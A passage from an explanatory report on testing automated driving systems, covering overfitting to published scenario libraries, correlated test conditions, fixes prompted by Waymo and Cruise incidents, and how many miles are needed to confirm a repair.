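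Something similar can happen in software without any intention to cheat. Suppose an ADS crashes in 5% of difficult cut-ins, and a library contains 200 of them. It fails about ten. Engineers make a narrow correction for each failure, and the vehicle then passes all 200. The formula for a clean record would put its failure rate below 1.5%, with 95% confidence, but that formula assumes that nobody used the tests to repair the vehicle. It might still fail nearly ten times in 200 new cut-ins.

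Assessors can counter overfitting to published tests by keeping some scenarios secret, or generating new ones for each assessment, and comparing the pass rates. If a vehicle passes 99% of the published tests and 94% of the new ones, the five-point gap measures the overfitting. Euro NCAP's random checks and the random draws that DGITM proposes follow the same principle, but they vary the numbers inside a known scenario, so they cannot detect a vehicle that does well only in known kinds of scenario.

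### Conditions that occur together

Some combinations of conditions look too rare to test because testers multiply the probabilities of the conditions as if they were independent. Suppose 10% of cut-ins happen on a wet road, 10% leave a short gap, and in 5% the other driver brakes immediately afterwards. If these were independent, all three would occur together in one cut-in in 2,000.

Rain slows traffic and creates queues, where drivers squeeze into short gaps and then brake. Suppose 10% of cut-ins happen on wet roads, 30% of those leave a short gap, and the driver brakes in 20% of those. The combination then occurs in one cut-in in 167. If a tester treated wet roads, short gaps and braking as independent and estimated one in 2,000, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 12, and any crash rate based on it would be wrong by the same factor.

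The power cut was an extreme case of one cause producing several conditions that the library lists separately. If one traffic light in 10,000 is dark at any moment and the lights fail independently, two neighbouring lights are both dark once in 100 million observations. In an outage, all the lights in a district fail together, traffic backs up, and every robotaxi needs help at the same time.

Testers can avoid some of these errors by drawing combinations of parameter values from recorded traffic instead of drawing each parameter separately. This works for rain and short gaps, which occur together often enough to measure, but not for a citywide outage that the logs have never recorded. To anticipate such events, hazard analysts have to ask what single event could change many parameters at once.

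### Learning from service

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a library can start incomplete and improve as the vehicles drive, because operators record failures and engineers turn each one into a new scenario. The UN rules of June 2026 require such monitoring. So far, monitoring has often found problems quickly, but the repairs have been less reliable.

Learning from failures on the road seems to have worked for an odd case in Phoenix. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software mispredicted where it would go. This scenario appears to have been missing from Waymo's library. The company began updating its fleet nine days later. Waymo also had 16 low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and late 2024, and changed the software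 in November 2024. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, after the company's recalls. A developer can also learn before anything goes wrong on the road. Waymo reviewed safety-driver takeovers and, as a result, added a group of scenarios to its library in which vehicles leave parking spaces and driveways.

With school buses, monitoring found the fault within about a week of the release reaching most of the fleet, and engineers identified a cause the next month, but the repair proved too narrow. The same thing happened with freeway closures between May and November. In both cases, the new scenario was probably too similar to the incidents that prompted it. An engineer who builds a scenario from the incidents in which robotaxis drove between cones should also vary the spacing, signs, lighting, traffic and reason for the closure, and include closures without any cones.

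Feedback also depends on honest reporting. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, so other developers could not have learned from them that a vehicle must check beneath itself before it moves. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Finally, somebody has to confirm that a repair works. By the three-over-rate formula from the first section, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would need these distances without a repeat to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure has become rarer:

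| How often the failure used to happen | Miles without a repeat | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | 3 million | Less than a week |
| Once in 10 million miles | 30 million | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Once in 100 million miles | 300 million | About 17 months |

If a repair is bad, frequent failures such as the school-bus violations soon recur, as they did in Austin. Even on the more pessimistic estimate, confirming a repair for a failure as rare as the Cruise dragging would have required 30 million miles, six times as far as Cruise had ever driven without a driver. A developer cannot wait that long, so it has to recreate the crash in simulation and on a track, varying where the person lies, which sensors can detect them and how the vehicle was hit.
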